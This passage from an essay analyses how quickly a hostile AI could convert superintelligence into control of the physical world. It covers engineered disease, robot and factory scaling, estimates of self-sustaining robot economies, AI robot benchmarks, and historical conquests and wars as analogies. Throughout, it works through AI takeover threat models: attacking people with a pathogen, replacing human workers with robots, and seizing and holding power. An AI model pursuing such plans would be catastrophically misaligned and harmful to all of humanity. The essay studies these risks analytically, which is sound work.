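These results are better evidence about the danger from inexperienced people with a chatbot than about the danger from a superintelligence. The models are more than a year old, and an AI with money could hire trained technicians, watch them through a camera and correct each mistake immediately, instead of waiting for a beginner to ask the right question. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. An AI that had to arrange this through other people would take longer.

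### Waiting for human bodies

Clinical trials, which test drugs in people, are the slowest part of drug development. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter them wins approval, which is close to the rate at which OpenAI's designs bound their targets. But a design that fails to bind takes a laboratory only a few weeks and little money to test, while a drug can fail after years of trials involving thousands of patients.

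More money and volunteers can shorten some of the waiting. Pfizer and BioNTech's main COVID vaccine trial enrolled about 43,000 people in 2020 and ran its final analysis after 170 of them had fallen ill with COVID. With more volunteers, it would have reached 170 cases sooner. But participants received their two doses three weeks apart, and the main analysis counted only illnesses that began at least a week after the second. Even with unlimited volunteers, the trial could not have produced a result on that measure in under 28 days.

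Drug trials take longer when the disease progresses slowly. In the main trial of lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, patients took the drug or a placebo for 18 months so that researchers could see whether the drug slowed the disease.

Better drugs would make trials smaller. Suppose a drug changes the average result by d, and results vary between patients with a standard deviation of σ. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold, each group needs about

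n ≈ 16(σ/d)²

patients. If d is a quarter of σ, each group needs about 256 people. If an AI designs a drug that works twice as well, each group needs only 64. The trial would be cheaper and could recruit its patients sooner, but each patient might still have to take the drug for 18 months.

An AI might also find an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that predicts how patients will do later. Doctors could then end a trial after weeks instead of years. But researchers would first have to show that the sign is reliable, and unless old trial records already show this, they would have to follow patients for years at least once.

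Clinical trials are subject to two of Amodei's limits, the speed of the outside world and human rules. But an AI trying to take over would have little use for an approved drug, so the length of trials is poor evidence of how long that would take.

### Pathogens as a route to power

*AI 2027* and several other takeover stories involve an engineered disease. People who hold the fast-conversion view have good reason to take this route seriously, because a disease copies itself in the people who catch it and so needs hardly any manufacturing, whereas a factory has to make every dose of a drug. An AI trying to cause harm would also have no reason to check for side effects. Of the four steps from an idea to power, this route almost eliminates production and might shorten testing.

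Critics can reply that design and testing would still take time. Drug trials test whether a drug is effective as well as safe, and many drugs fail because they don't work well enough. Being willing to hurt people doesn't help an AI predict what a new organism will do. Natural epidemics prove that diseases can spread around the world, but, like algae, they are weak evidence that anyone could design a new disease quickly.

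The effects on a whole population would be even harder to predict than the effects on one person. Suppose an attacker doesn't know whether each infected person will infect two others on average or three. If the outbreak starts with one person, the tenth round of infections contains about 1,000 people in the first case and 59,000 in the second. The real number also depends on whether people stay at home, close borders or develop a treatment, and on whether the disease changes as it spreads.

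An attacker can't test this on a whole society in a laboratory, and a trial on a real population could reveal the plan. A secret attacker might also get only one try, since a failed attack would alert everyone.

An AI might not need an accurate prediction if any of a wide range of terrible outcomes would serve its aim. This argument is strong if the AI aims only to do damage, and weaker if it needs a particular result, such as leaving too few people to resist it but enough to run the power stations. A RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction did not rule out disease as the means, but concluded that extinction would be very hard to achieve.

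The same advances in biology would help defenders. AI can already design binders in a day or two, and some of them might become treatments. But defenders would have to test, manufacture and deliver a treatment to billions of people while the disease spread on its own. That gives the attacker an advantage in speed, though people can also slow an epidemic without a new drug by staying apart and filtering the air.

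Killing many people also does not necessarily bring control. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the mid-fourteenth century, yet most of its kingdoms survived, and England and France were fighting each other again within a few years. The Spanish conquest of Mexico is better evidence that mass death can help a conqueror. An epidemic struck the Aztec capital in 1520 and weakened its defence before it fell the following year, but the Spaniards and their local allies had an army ready to take the city. An AI would likewise need some force of its own, human or mechanical, to exploit the chaos.

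An AI that attacked people with a disease would also need workers to keep its computers running, and the disease might kill them. The AIs in *AI 2027* avoid this problem by waiting until there are enough robots to do the work, though the attack itself could then be very fast.

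## How fast factories and robots could multiply

The AIs in *AI 2027* put off their attack until robots can replace the people they plan to kill, and by the end of 2028 they have factories making a million robots a month. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, estimate that the whole world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. To get from one rate to the other in three and a half years, production would have to double every four or five months. (The comparison is rough, because the robots in the story come in other shapes too.)

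Humanoid production has been doubling about every six months, but Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend. Production is so small that a few thousand extra robots can double it, and most buyers want them for research or publicity. Four-legged robots, which companies buy to inspect and guard sites, are a better guide. The world made about 81,000 of them in 2025, and production doubles every ten months. Factory robot arms are an older business. The world made 570,000 of them in 2025, and production doubles about every eight years.

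If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, money would be no obstacle to making more, but building the factories would still take time. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to its first trial cars in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China. In most Western countries, building a plant takes two years or more, though a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, about 40,000 workers to build it and then 40,000 to 120,000 to run it. That is a small workforce compared with the American car industry, which employs about a million people, including those who make parts.

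Gearboxes would probably run short first. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so each large joint needs a precise gearbox to trade speed for force. The world makes about 3 million a year of the type used in a humanoid's thighs and other load-bearing joints, and each robot needs six. That limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year, even if robot makers bought every one of these gearboxes. This is still about 30 times 2025 production. Gearbox factories don't need the clean rooms that chip factories do, and Denain and Rivière think a rush of demand could raise output 10 to 30 times by 2030.

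### What wars did for production

Wars show how fast factories can expand when a government wants something badly. The first two columns of figures below come from Denain and Rivière, and the last is calculated from the second. If production grows by a factor of m each year, it doubles in 12 × ln 2 / ln m months.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
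| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 16 months |

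Even synthetic rubber, the fastest of these, took four years to grow from almost nothing into a full industry. In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable to robots, the war made the yearly growth factor 1.4 to 2.2 times larger.

They then suppose that demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027. Wartime growth rates alone would bring production to 10–30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. After allowing for limits on factories and gearboxes, they consider 1.5–3 million clearly achievable and 5–10 million plausible, while anything above 15 million would need unusual luck. Drone production is easier to expand, as Ukraine's suppliers showed by starting in small workshops and reaching millions a year. An output of 100–200 million drones of all kinds a year looks achievable, compared with 16 million in 2025.

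These projections assume that ordinary people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. They are therefore a poor guide to how fast a superintelligence could eventually expand production, though they give a good estimate of the factories and robots it would have at the start.

### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, covers what Epoch AI set aside and divides an industrial explosion into three stages.

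In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them, as it does in the factories of *AI 2027*. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become about twice as productive, better-run firms would triple output, and former office workers taking manual jobs would double it again. The tripling looks optimistic, since the best firms also have better equipment, which an AI can't provide by giving advice.

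In the second stage, robots replace the workers. One factory makes motors, another makes the machines that make motors, and together they can make everything they contain, so no single robot has to be able to copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, which Davidson and Hadshar expect to be faster still, though it depends on something like mechanosynthesis becoming practical.

They estimate the doubling time at the start of the second stage in two ways. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using buildings and equipment worth $5.4 trillion. If everything they produced were new buildings and equipment, they would double their stock in

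5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Davidson and Hadshar expect that superhuman management could make this two to four times faster, which gives about a year or less.

The other estimate is based on how soon a robot would pay for itself. A robot that works day and night, and twice as well as an average person, does the work of six people. If each earns $40,000 a year, that work is worth $240,000 a year, so a robot costing $100,000 pays for itself in five months. But $100,000 is the price of a robot from a factory that already exists. Doubling the number of robots in five months would also mean doubling the number of factories in that time, at enormous cost. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to one or two years, then lower it to about one year because AI would make the engineering cheaper.

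They call the whole piece a rough research note, and its appendix ends with a longer estimate of "a few years". Both methods also measure everything in dollars, which hides shortages. If chip-making machines are scarce, cars of equal value can't replace them.

The doublings should get faster, because manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they make more of something. Davidson and Hadshar guess from the records of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the doubling time halved. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months, so the number of robots would grow 512-fold in just over five years. If the pattern continued forever, it would fit infinitely many doublings into six years, so some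 physical limit must end it.

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the limit on how fast robots could multiply. A female fruit fly can lay 100 eggs a day, and an egg becomes an adult in a week, so in ideal conditions the population can double in about a day. Rats can double in about six weeks. They conclude that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

The analogy with animals is weak. A laboratory fly eats food that other organisms have made and needs no mines, chip factories or power stations, all of which a robot economy has to double each time it doubles itself. Flies also can't follow instructions, as Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge, so nobody could switch them from breeding to building a steelworks. Rats are cleverer, but they couldn't do this either. Animal breeding rates also don't set an upper limit on how fast robots could multiply, because evolution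 didn't select animals for speed of reproduction alone.

### Calculating the fastest growth

A better way to estimate the speed is to list everything factories need to make more factories. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), does this with government records in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

The records are input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Each column lists what one industry bought from every other industry in a year. The column for aluminium, for example, includes electricity, ore and machining. Other tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns and how fast they wear out. American military planners used such tables after the Second World War to study how quickly industry could return to making weapons. The newest detailed American tables cover 2017 and about 400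 industries.

A tiny economy with two industries shows how a growth rate follows from such a table. Suppose a machine can do one of two jobs. It can assemble one new machine a year, or it can smelt enough steel for two. Making one new machine a year therefore takes one machine to assemble it and half of another machine's time to smelt the steel, or 1.5 machines altogether. The economy can grow by at most

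1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67 per year

If each new machine starts work at once, the economy doubles in (ln 2)/0.67 years, or just over a year. It grows this fast only when two-thirds of the machines assemble and one-third smelt. With any other split, either steel piles up or assemblers stand idle.

The same reasoning works for 400 industries. Let x be a list of how much each industry produces. Then

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

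Here Ax is the materials that production uses up, Dx is the replacements for worn-out equipment, and Kx is all the equipment and buildings the industries need. The economy grows at rate g, so it has to add gKx of new equipment and buildings each year. Nothing is left over for consumers. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest g for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation.

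Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026) calculates how fast the American economy could grow if robots and computers replaced all the workers. After allowing for construction delays and poorer ores, he finds a doubling time of 1.2 years if factories run for as many hours as they could in a national emergency, or nine months if they never stop.

Today's economy takes decades to double. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Building many more factories would be of little use without more people to work in them. If robots can do the work, the economy can put far more of its output into growth.

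The robots are a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. In Binder's results, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time at today's factory hours from about 15 months to just over two years, which is a larger effect than his claim that it would not matter much suggests.

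Other assumptions can shorten the doubling time. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* assumes that robots would use methods that suit them, instead of copying methods designed for expensive human workers. They don't need offices, and they can go back to older methods that used more labour but less machinery, like those of a 1947 steel mill. They can also use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years is wasteful in an economy that doubles every year. Binder also includes a gain from better management, but he thinks AI could close only about a third of the productivity gap between factories, so his gain is much smaller than Davidson and Hadshar's threefold one. With all these changes, the economy doubles every four to eight months without any new technology.

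At one doubling a year, going from 10 million robots to 1 billion takes

log₂(1,000,000,000 / 10,000,000) = log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 years

The answer is always 6.6 doublings, so the time depends entirely on how long a doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Basis | Time from 10 million to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Binder, if industry gives up fossil fuels | 13 years |
| 1 year | Binder's main estimate, and roughly Davidson and Hadshar's | 6.6 years |
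| 6 months | Binder, with methods chosen for robots | 3.3 years |
| 6 weeks | Rats | 9 months |
| 1 day | Fruit flies | 1 week |

### Why the first doubling is slow

Binder's doubling times are all for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy mostly makes things for people to consume. Suppose the two-industry economy starts with 100 machines, but 90 of them can only make toys. The other ten grow at the maximum rate of 67% a year. They have to become 110 before the total reaches 200, which takes 3.6 years. The next doubling, to 400, takes only about a year and a half, because by then most of the machines are making more machines.

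*The AI industrial explosion part 2* finds the same pattern in the real tables. Machinery and metal production can double within months, because the economy now makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity output grows much more slowly, because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment for what they produce. Binder estimates that it would double in about four years and again in about two more, while people keep consuming as much as they do now.

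Binder's model has about 20 million robots around the fourth year, which is not far from Denain and Rivière's plausible figure for Epoch AI of 5 to 10 million humanoids built per year after three years. The studies differ mostly in their assumptions. Epoch AI's keeps human managers and stops before robots build many robots, while Binder's assumes complete automation from the first day and no new technology. Neither includes a superintelligence inventing better machines, so both could underestimate how fast robots would multiply. But both suggest that someone starting with today's factories would need several years to build tens of millions of robots.

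An AI might control only a small part of the economy at first. In a simpler version of the model, investors put 13% of national income each year into an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes, and total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. Because the sector grows exponentially, investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only about seven years. But a hostile AI that started this small would have to protect its growing industry from governments for all twelve years.

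Binder's calculations also don't estimate how likely any of this is. Someone who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the calculations showed that an industrial explosion was possible but provided very little information about its likelihood. Binder's timeline starts only once AI can do all the necessary work at a competitive cost, and people would still have to allow it to do that work.

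### Suppliers, chips and power

In a 2024 essay, the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner imagined robot factories quickly covering the Nevada desert. The Nautilus article *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* objects that factories need materials, which other robots would have to mine and transport, and those robots would need factories too. Nobody can greatly expand production of one advanced product without expanding all its suppliers. The article concludes that a robot revolution would take decades at best.

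The objection is right about suppliers, but it doesn't follow that growth would take decades. Binder's tables include the mines, steelworks, power stations and machine shops, and his growth rate is the fastest at which all of them can expand together. Because they must all expand, his economy takes about a year to double, even though a single robot can pay for itself in six weeks. The first doubling takes so long for the same reason.

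The tables could still miss a bottleneck in one narrow product. They have no robot industry, so Binder represents one as a mixture of 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. That mixture can't reveal a shortage of gearboxes for robots' thighs. Advanced chips may be a more serious case, since one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the finest patterns on them. When a reader of part 1 suggested that chips would be the main bottleneck, Binder answered that they are only a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that building more factories can make up for long delays. But he admitted that he had not studied this in detail, and that a shortage could be hidden in a larger category.

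He has a good reply to people who say some jobs will resist automation. If humans still have to do one task in 20, the people who used to do the other 19 can move to that one. Production could then grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This only works if people cooperate, so it's little help to an AI that has killed or is at war with them.

Power may limit growth more than materials do. Mining is only about 1% of output, so it could become several times more expensive without slowing growth much. A solar panel, however, has to generate as much energy as was used to make it before it can contribute to making another. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, panels alone can't double in much less than ten days, however cheap everything else is. Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate the energy used to make them.

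*The AI industrial explosion part 4* describes a much lighter solar power system, with panels that need to last only a year. The system, including the factories that make it, could double in ten days to a month. This is a better argument for very fast growth than the one from flies, because it adds up the energy needed to make real parts. But it relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and it covers only power. Binder thinks vehicles, robots and chips might well double more slowly because of their long supply chains.

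### How well AI can control robots

All of these growth rates assume that AI can use a robot about as well as a person uses her body. General-purpose language models are still well short of this, but they are improving very quickly.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on ten household and factory tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new rooms. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded in all ten attempts at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor belt, which is close to real factory work. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and together the models put only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

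Success rates with real robots are lower. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports a test by the robotics company XDOF in which models controlled a two-armed robot and tried 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% and became the first model to unfold a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

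Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several such tests. On five of them, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it has some interest in making the field look exciting, but it also reports that robots are still slow and can't do most of the real-world tasks reliably.

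The best factory result comes from a more specialised system. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a new robot model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). A humanoid running it worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, taking metal brackets from bins and placing them in containers in the order the line needed them. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the robot succeeded 96% of the time, but DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts it made or how long they took.

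At a 96% success rate, the robot fails once in every 25 attempts. That might be good enough for a car company, since one person could look after several robots. Without people, another robot would have to notice each failure and fix it.

Robots may not need very good hands. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer says he had expected tasks like inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but robots managed them with cameras and simple grippers. Simple hands also need fewer of the small gearboxes and motors that could limit production.

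Better control software can reach every compatible robot as soon as it is ready. Factories around the world already have more than four million robot arms, and most of them repeat preprogrammed movements. A superintelligence could make many of them far more useful within days, but new software wouldn't enable them to travel to a broken power line.

### Surviving without people

To do without people, an AI would need only enough robots to keep its own computers running and replace whatever wears out, not a billion of them. Nobody knows how many that is, but Cotra's guess that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people is a starting point for an estimate.

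Suppose the number is 30 million people, each working 2,000 hours a year. A robot that never stops works 8,760 hours a year, so if it works as fast and as well as a person, about 7 million robots could replace them. Binder's series assumes that a robot's body uses about one kilowatt, so 7 million bodies would use about 7 gigawatts.

The robots would also need computers to control them. Binder uses a central estimate of 10^15 operations a second to match a human brain. A server with eight chips can do 30 times that, so 7 million robots would need about 230,000 servers, which would contain nearly 2 million chips and use about 3 gigawatts. AI companies already own more chips than that. Altogether the AI would need around 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large power stations.

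The estimate for the brain could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. If it is 100 times too low, the AI needs nearly 200 million chips and more than half as much power as the United States uses on average. If the central estimate is about right, robots are scarcer than chips or power. The seven million robots needed are more than 400 times the number of humanoids the world made in 2025. On Denain and Rivière's more optimistic projections, the world might have that many in about 2030 or 2031. If the robots worked at half a person's speed, twice as many would be needed.

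Then the AI has to keep everything repaired. Accountants typically write off 10 to 20% of the value of equipment each year. If 15% of the robots wore out each year, the AI would have to build about a million new ones a year to keep 7 million. If its chips failed at the same rate and it couldn't make more, it would lose half of them in a little over four years.

Real machines may last longer than this, because accountants also write off equipment that still works but is out of date. If the AI also began with 20 times as many chips as it needed and lost 15% each year, it would have enough for 18 years. It could spend that time learning to make simpler chips, which would be slower but need much less advanced factories. So an AI could keep running for years without a chip industry, but not for long without electricity or robots that can mend power lines and each other.

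The total might be far below 7 million, since an AI needs no food, houses or schools. It also doesn't have to train each robot separately, because it can load an electrician's skills into a robot one day and a welder's the next. But the robots would have to be able to do every essential job. If they could do 95% of the jobs but nobody could repair the power grid's large transformers, the grid would eventually fail.

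An AI that left those jobs to surviving people would need far fewer robots and could act years earlier, but it would depend on people it had attacked. A patient AI could wait until people had built robots for the last few jobs as well.

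## From new technology to victory in war

Even if robots could keep an AI's computers running without human help, people could still bomb the power stations that supply them. To win, an AI would have to use better technology to control opponents who fight back, and past wars offer some evidence of how long that takes. The atomic bomb is the best-documented case. Physicists calculated that it was possible, the US government built it in secret, and no other country had one for four years.

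### Six years to the bomb

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1933 | Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, thinks of a nuclear chain reaction |
| December 1938 | Chemists in Berlin split uranium |
| August 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb may be possible |
| March 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees in Britain, estimate how much uranium a bomb would need |
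| September 1942 | General Leslie Groves takes charge of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb |
| February 1943 | Builders start work on the first large uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee |
| September 1944 | The first full-size reactor for making plutonium starts up at Hanford, Washington |
| 16 July 1945 | Scientists test a plutonium bomb in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft drop a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki |

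Six years passed between Einstein's letter and Hiroshima. For about the first three, the United States mostly formed committees and paid for small experiments. Once Groves was in charge, the project took just under three years, so a more persuasive adviser in 1939 might have saved a lot of time without knowing any more physics.

Only about one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235, the kind suited to a bomb. Frisch and Peierls calculated that a kilogram of it might be enough for one. They were right that an aeroplane could carry the bomb, which persuaded the British government to take the idea seriously. But they underestimated the amount roughly fiftyfold, because nobody had measured how easily fast neutrons split uranium-235 and they guessed much too high.

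Most of the work went into making the explosive material. Uranium-235 is chemically almost identical to ordinary uranium and only about 1% lighter, so separating the two took enormous plants. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending up to the end of 1945 at $1.19 billion for Oak Ridge and $390 million for Hanford, together about 84% of the total. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, cost $74 million, or 4%. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, only a couple of thousand of them at Los Alamos.

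The scientists at Los Alamos finished designing the uranium bomb by early 1945, then had to wait until late July for enough uranium. Even if they had received a perfect design on the day they arrived, they could hardly have used the bomb any sooner.

### One bomb tested, one not

The uranium bomb fired one piece of uranium down a gun barrel into another. Its designers had tested the gun and measured how smaller pieces of uranium behaved, and they were confident enough to skip a full test before the bomb was dropped on Hiroshima. They also had no uranium to spare for one.

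Los Alamos had planned to use a gun for plutonium too. But in the spring of 1944 the first samples from a reactor turned out to contain too much of a form of plutonium that splits by itself. Its stray neutrons would have set the bomb off too early and ruined the explosion. Glenn Seaborg, one of plutonium's discoverers, had warned of this a year earlier, but nobody could tell how bad the problem would be until a reactor had produced a sample.

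The laboratory had to switch to a much harder design that used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The scientists were unsure enough about it to run a test, and they bet on the size of the explosion. Their guesses ranged from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, guessed 300 tons, but the actual figure was over 20,000.

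Hanford's first reactor unexpectedly shut down within a day or so of starting up, because the reaction was producing a gas that absorbed neutrons. The engineers had ignored the physicists' figure of 1,500 fuel tubes and built 2,004, and filling the extra tubes overcame the problem. Defenders of fast conversion have this kind of safety margin in mind.

They can also point out that both bomb designs worked on the first detonation, although the designers had only mechanical calculators and punched-card machines. The full-scale explosion was the most important step, and one design needed no test of it while the other needed one. That is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture of a superintelligence succeeding in few attempts than to decades of trial and error.

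Supporters of slow conversion can reply that the explosion was the last step, and that the plants and reactors behind it took more than two years to build. A superintelligence might have chosen better plants. Groves's project dropped the gas centrifuge from its production plans in 1942, but centrifuges later became the usual way to enrich uranium because they need far less electricity. However, the project was trying several methods at once, so knowing the best one in advance would have saved more money than time.

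The Soviet bomb project is close to an experiment on how much it helps to be given a working design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union had an obedient workforce and a ruler who gave the project whatever it asked for, but it still took until August 1949 to test a close copy. Soviet scientists spent much of those four years finding uranium and building a reactor, which started up in June 1948. A richer country would probably have been faster, since the war had ruined much of the Soviet Union.

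### Four years of monopoly

Japan announced its surrender six days after Nagasaki. By then it had already lost most of its navy, American bombers had burned dozens of its cities, and the Soviet Union had just attacked its army in China. The atomic bomb worked within days against an opponent that was already close to defeat.

The atomic bomb helped the United States much less against the Soviet Union. Many workers left the bomb plants after the war, and the country had about nine bombs in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and around fifty in mid-1948. Crews stored them in pieces and needed more than two days to assemble one. The Soviet Union still had no bomb when it blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, and the Americans responded by flying in food and coal.

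Atomic bombs could in principle decide a war long before any country had enough of them to do so. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated the effects of an attack with 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, assuming it went exactly to plan. The attack would kill about 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but it would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning much of Western Europe.

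American leaders also didn't want to conquer the world. Their voters wanted the soldiers home, and few would have supported killing millions of people to prevent a war that might never come. A hostile AI would have neither of these restraints. It might also make much better use of a four-year head start. The United States took until 1952 to test a hydrogen bomb, whereas a superintelligence might be several inventions ahead by the time its rivals copied the first. But it would still face the shortage of bombs.

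### Small forces that took large states

Kokotajlo objects to picturing such a contest as one side against the rest. He draws on three conquests he described in 2020 in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men and a few cannons. Within 28 months he had taken the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, asked to meet the emperor in peace, and took him hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and sometimes fewer cannons than his enemies, but by 1513 he had seized many of the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean.

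Kokotajlo argues that the three had somewhat better weapons and ships, but not overwhelming technology. They also had experience of conquering foreign places, which made them good at judging whom to befriend and when to break a promise. They learned about their enemies as they went, and spent much of their time fighting other Spaniards and Portuguese. An AI might therefore need only a modest advantage, and perhaps no new physical technology.

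The obvious objection is that Cortés's local allies did most of the fighting. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, who had their own reasons to hate the Aztecs. Kokotajlo treats these allies as part of the lesson, but they change what the example is evidence for, because Cortés found an army that already existed and wanted the same enemy defeated, rather than building one in two years.

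Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, also objected in the comments that disease mostly explained the conquests. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and the survivors had just fought a civil war over who should rule. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He also argued that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90%, a small force had still beaten one a thousand times its size, rather than ten thousand times. Barnett answered that a society that has lost most of its people may have less than a tenth of its strength left, because its chain of command could collapse completely.

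Kokotajlo initially cautioned that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew this caveat after reading three history books. The order of events in Mexico gives him some support, since Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and won important allies before smallpox arrived. The argument is weaker for Peru, where the epidemic and the civil war preceded the Spanish conquest.

The examples also leave out some failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men. Four members of the expedition survived. Narváez had much the same technology as Cortés, but Florida had no emperor to capture and no large empire with resentful subjects. Afonso himself failed to take Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea.

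The evidence on timing is also mixed. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in an afternoon, but the Spanish didn't defeat the last independent Inca state until 1572, forty years later. An AI that took control of a government might likewise win its most important victory very quickly and then spend years putting down resistance.

### How long an advantage lasts in Ukraine

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, each side has been able to see and copy what the other was doing, so new weapons have soon lost their advantage. The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025) reports that a new battlefield technology lasted about seven months before being replaced in the 2022 phase of the war, three to four months in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025. It gives no source for these figures, but other estimates are similar. Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian drones, put the cycle at between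 two weeks and three months, according to CEPA, a Washington research group. Zagorodnyuk (2026), who was Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, describes cycles of months, weeks and sometimes days in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*.

Some advantages disappear because the other side finds a simple way to counter them. In October 2025, Russian armoured vehicles began advancing under thick fog, which blinded the ordinary cameras on Ukrainian drones. Russia's gains rose to about 27 square miles a day at the start of December. Ukraine fitted many of its drones with thermal cameras, and by the end of the month the gains had fallen to four square miles a day. Russia also had 35,000 soldiers killed or wounded that month, so the cameras may not explain the whole fall.

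More recently, Russia introduced jet-powered attack drones, which were too fast for many of Ukraine's defences. In the summer of 2026, Ukraine stopped only 50 to 60% of them. By late November it was stopping 77.4%, according to Ukrainian military figures reported in Muchitsch's *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (2026). Russia launched 1,126 of these drones in one week that month, and 255 got through. At the summer's rates, about 450 to 560 would have. Ukraine had roughly halved the share that got through in a few months, though 255 drones in a week can still do severe damage.

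The inventor of a weapon doesn't always get the benefit. Drones controlled through a thin trailing optical fibre are immune to radio jamming. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ukraine experimented with them from 2022 but had trouble producing enough, and that Russia began making them in large numbers in November 2024. An AI that invented many new weapons would have the same problem if its opponents had the factories to make them.

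A faster side can still do very well. According to Honcharuk's *Winning Time* (2026), Ukraine's separate drone branch has about 2.5% of the country's military personnel and has caused roughly a third of Russian losses over the past year. Honcharuk advised the branch's first commander, so he may be biased in its favor. But even he writes that speed does not cancel firepower, because a slower side can keep compensating with more soldiers and equipment. Russia has done this for nearly five years.

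Zagorodnyuk thinks the new weapons favour defence, at least for now. Drones watch the front constantly, and any large force that gathers there gets hit before it can attack. This would make it harder for an AI with a modest robot army to conquer territory, and also harder for people to retake an island or factory zone that the AI had already fortified.

### What a first strike would have to disable

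Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and several have spent decades making sure that no surprise attack could destroy their whole arsenal. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after such an attack a secure second strike. It gives other countries a very good reason not to attack, because their own cities could be destroyed in return.

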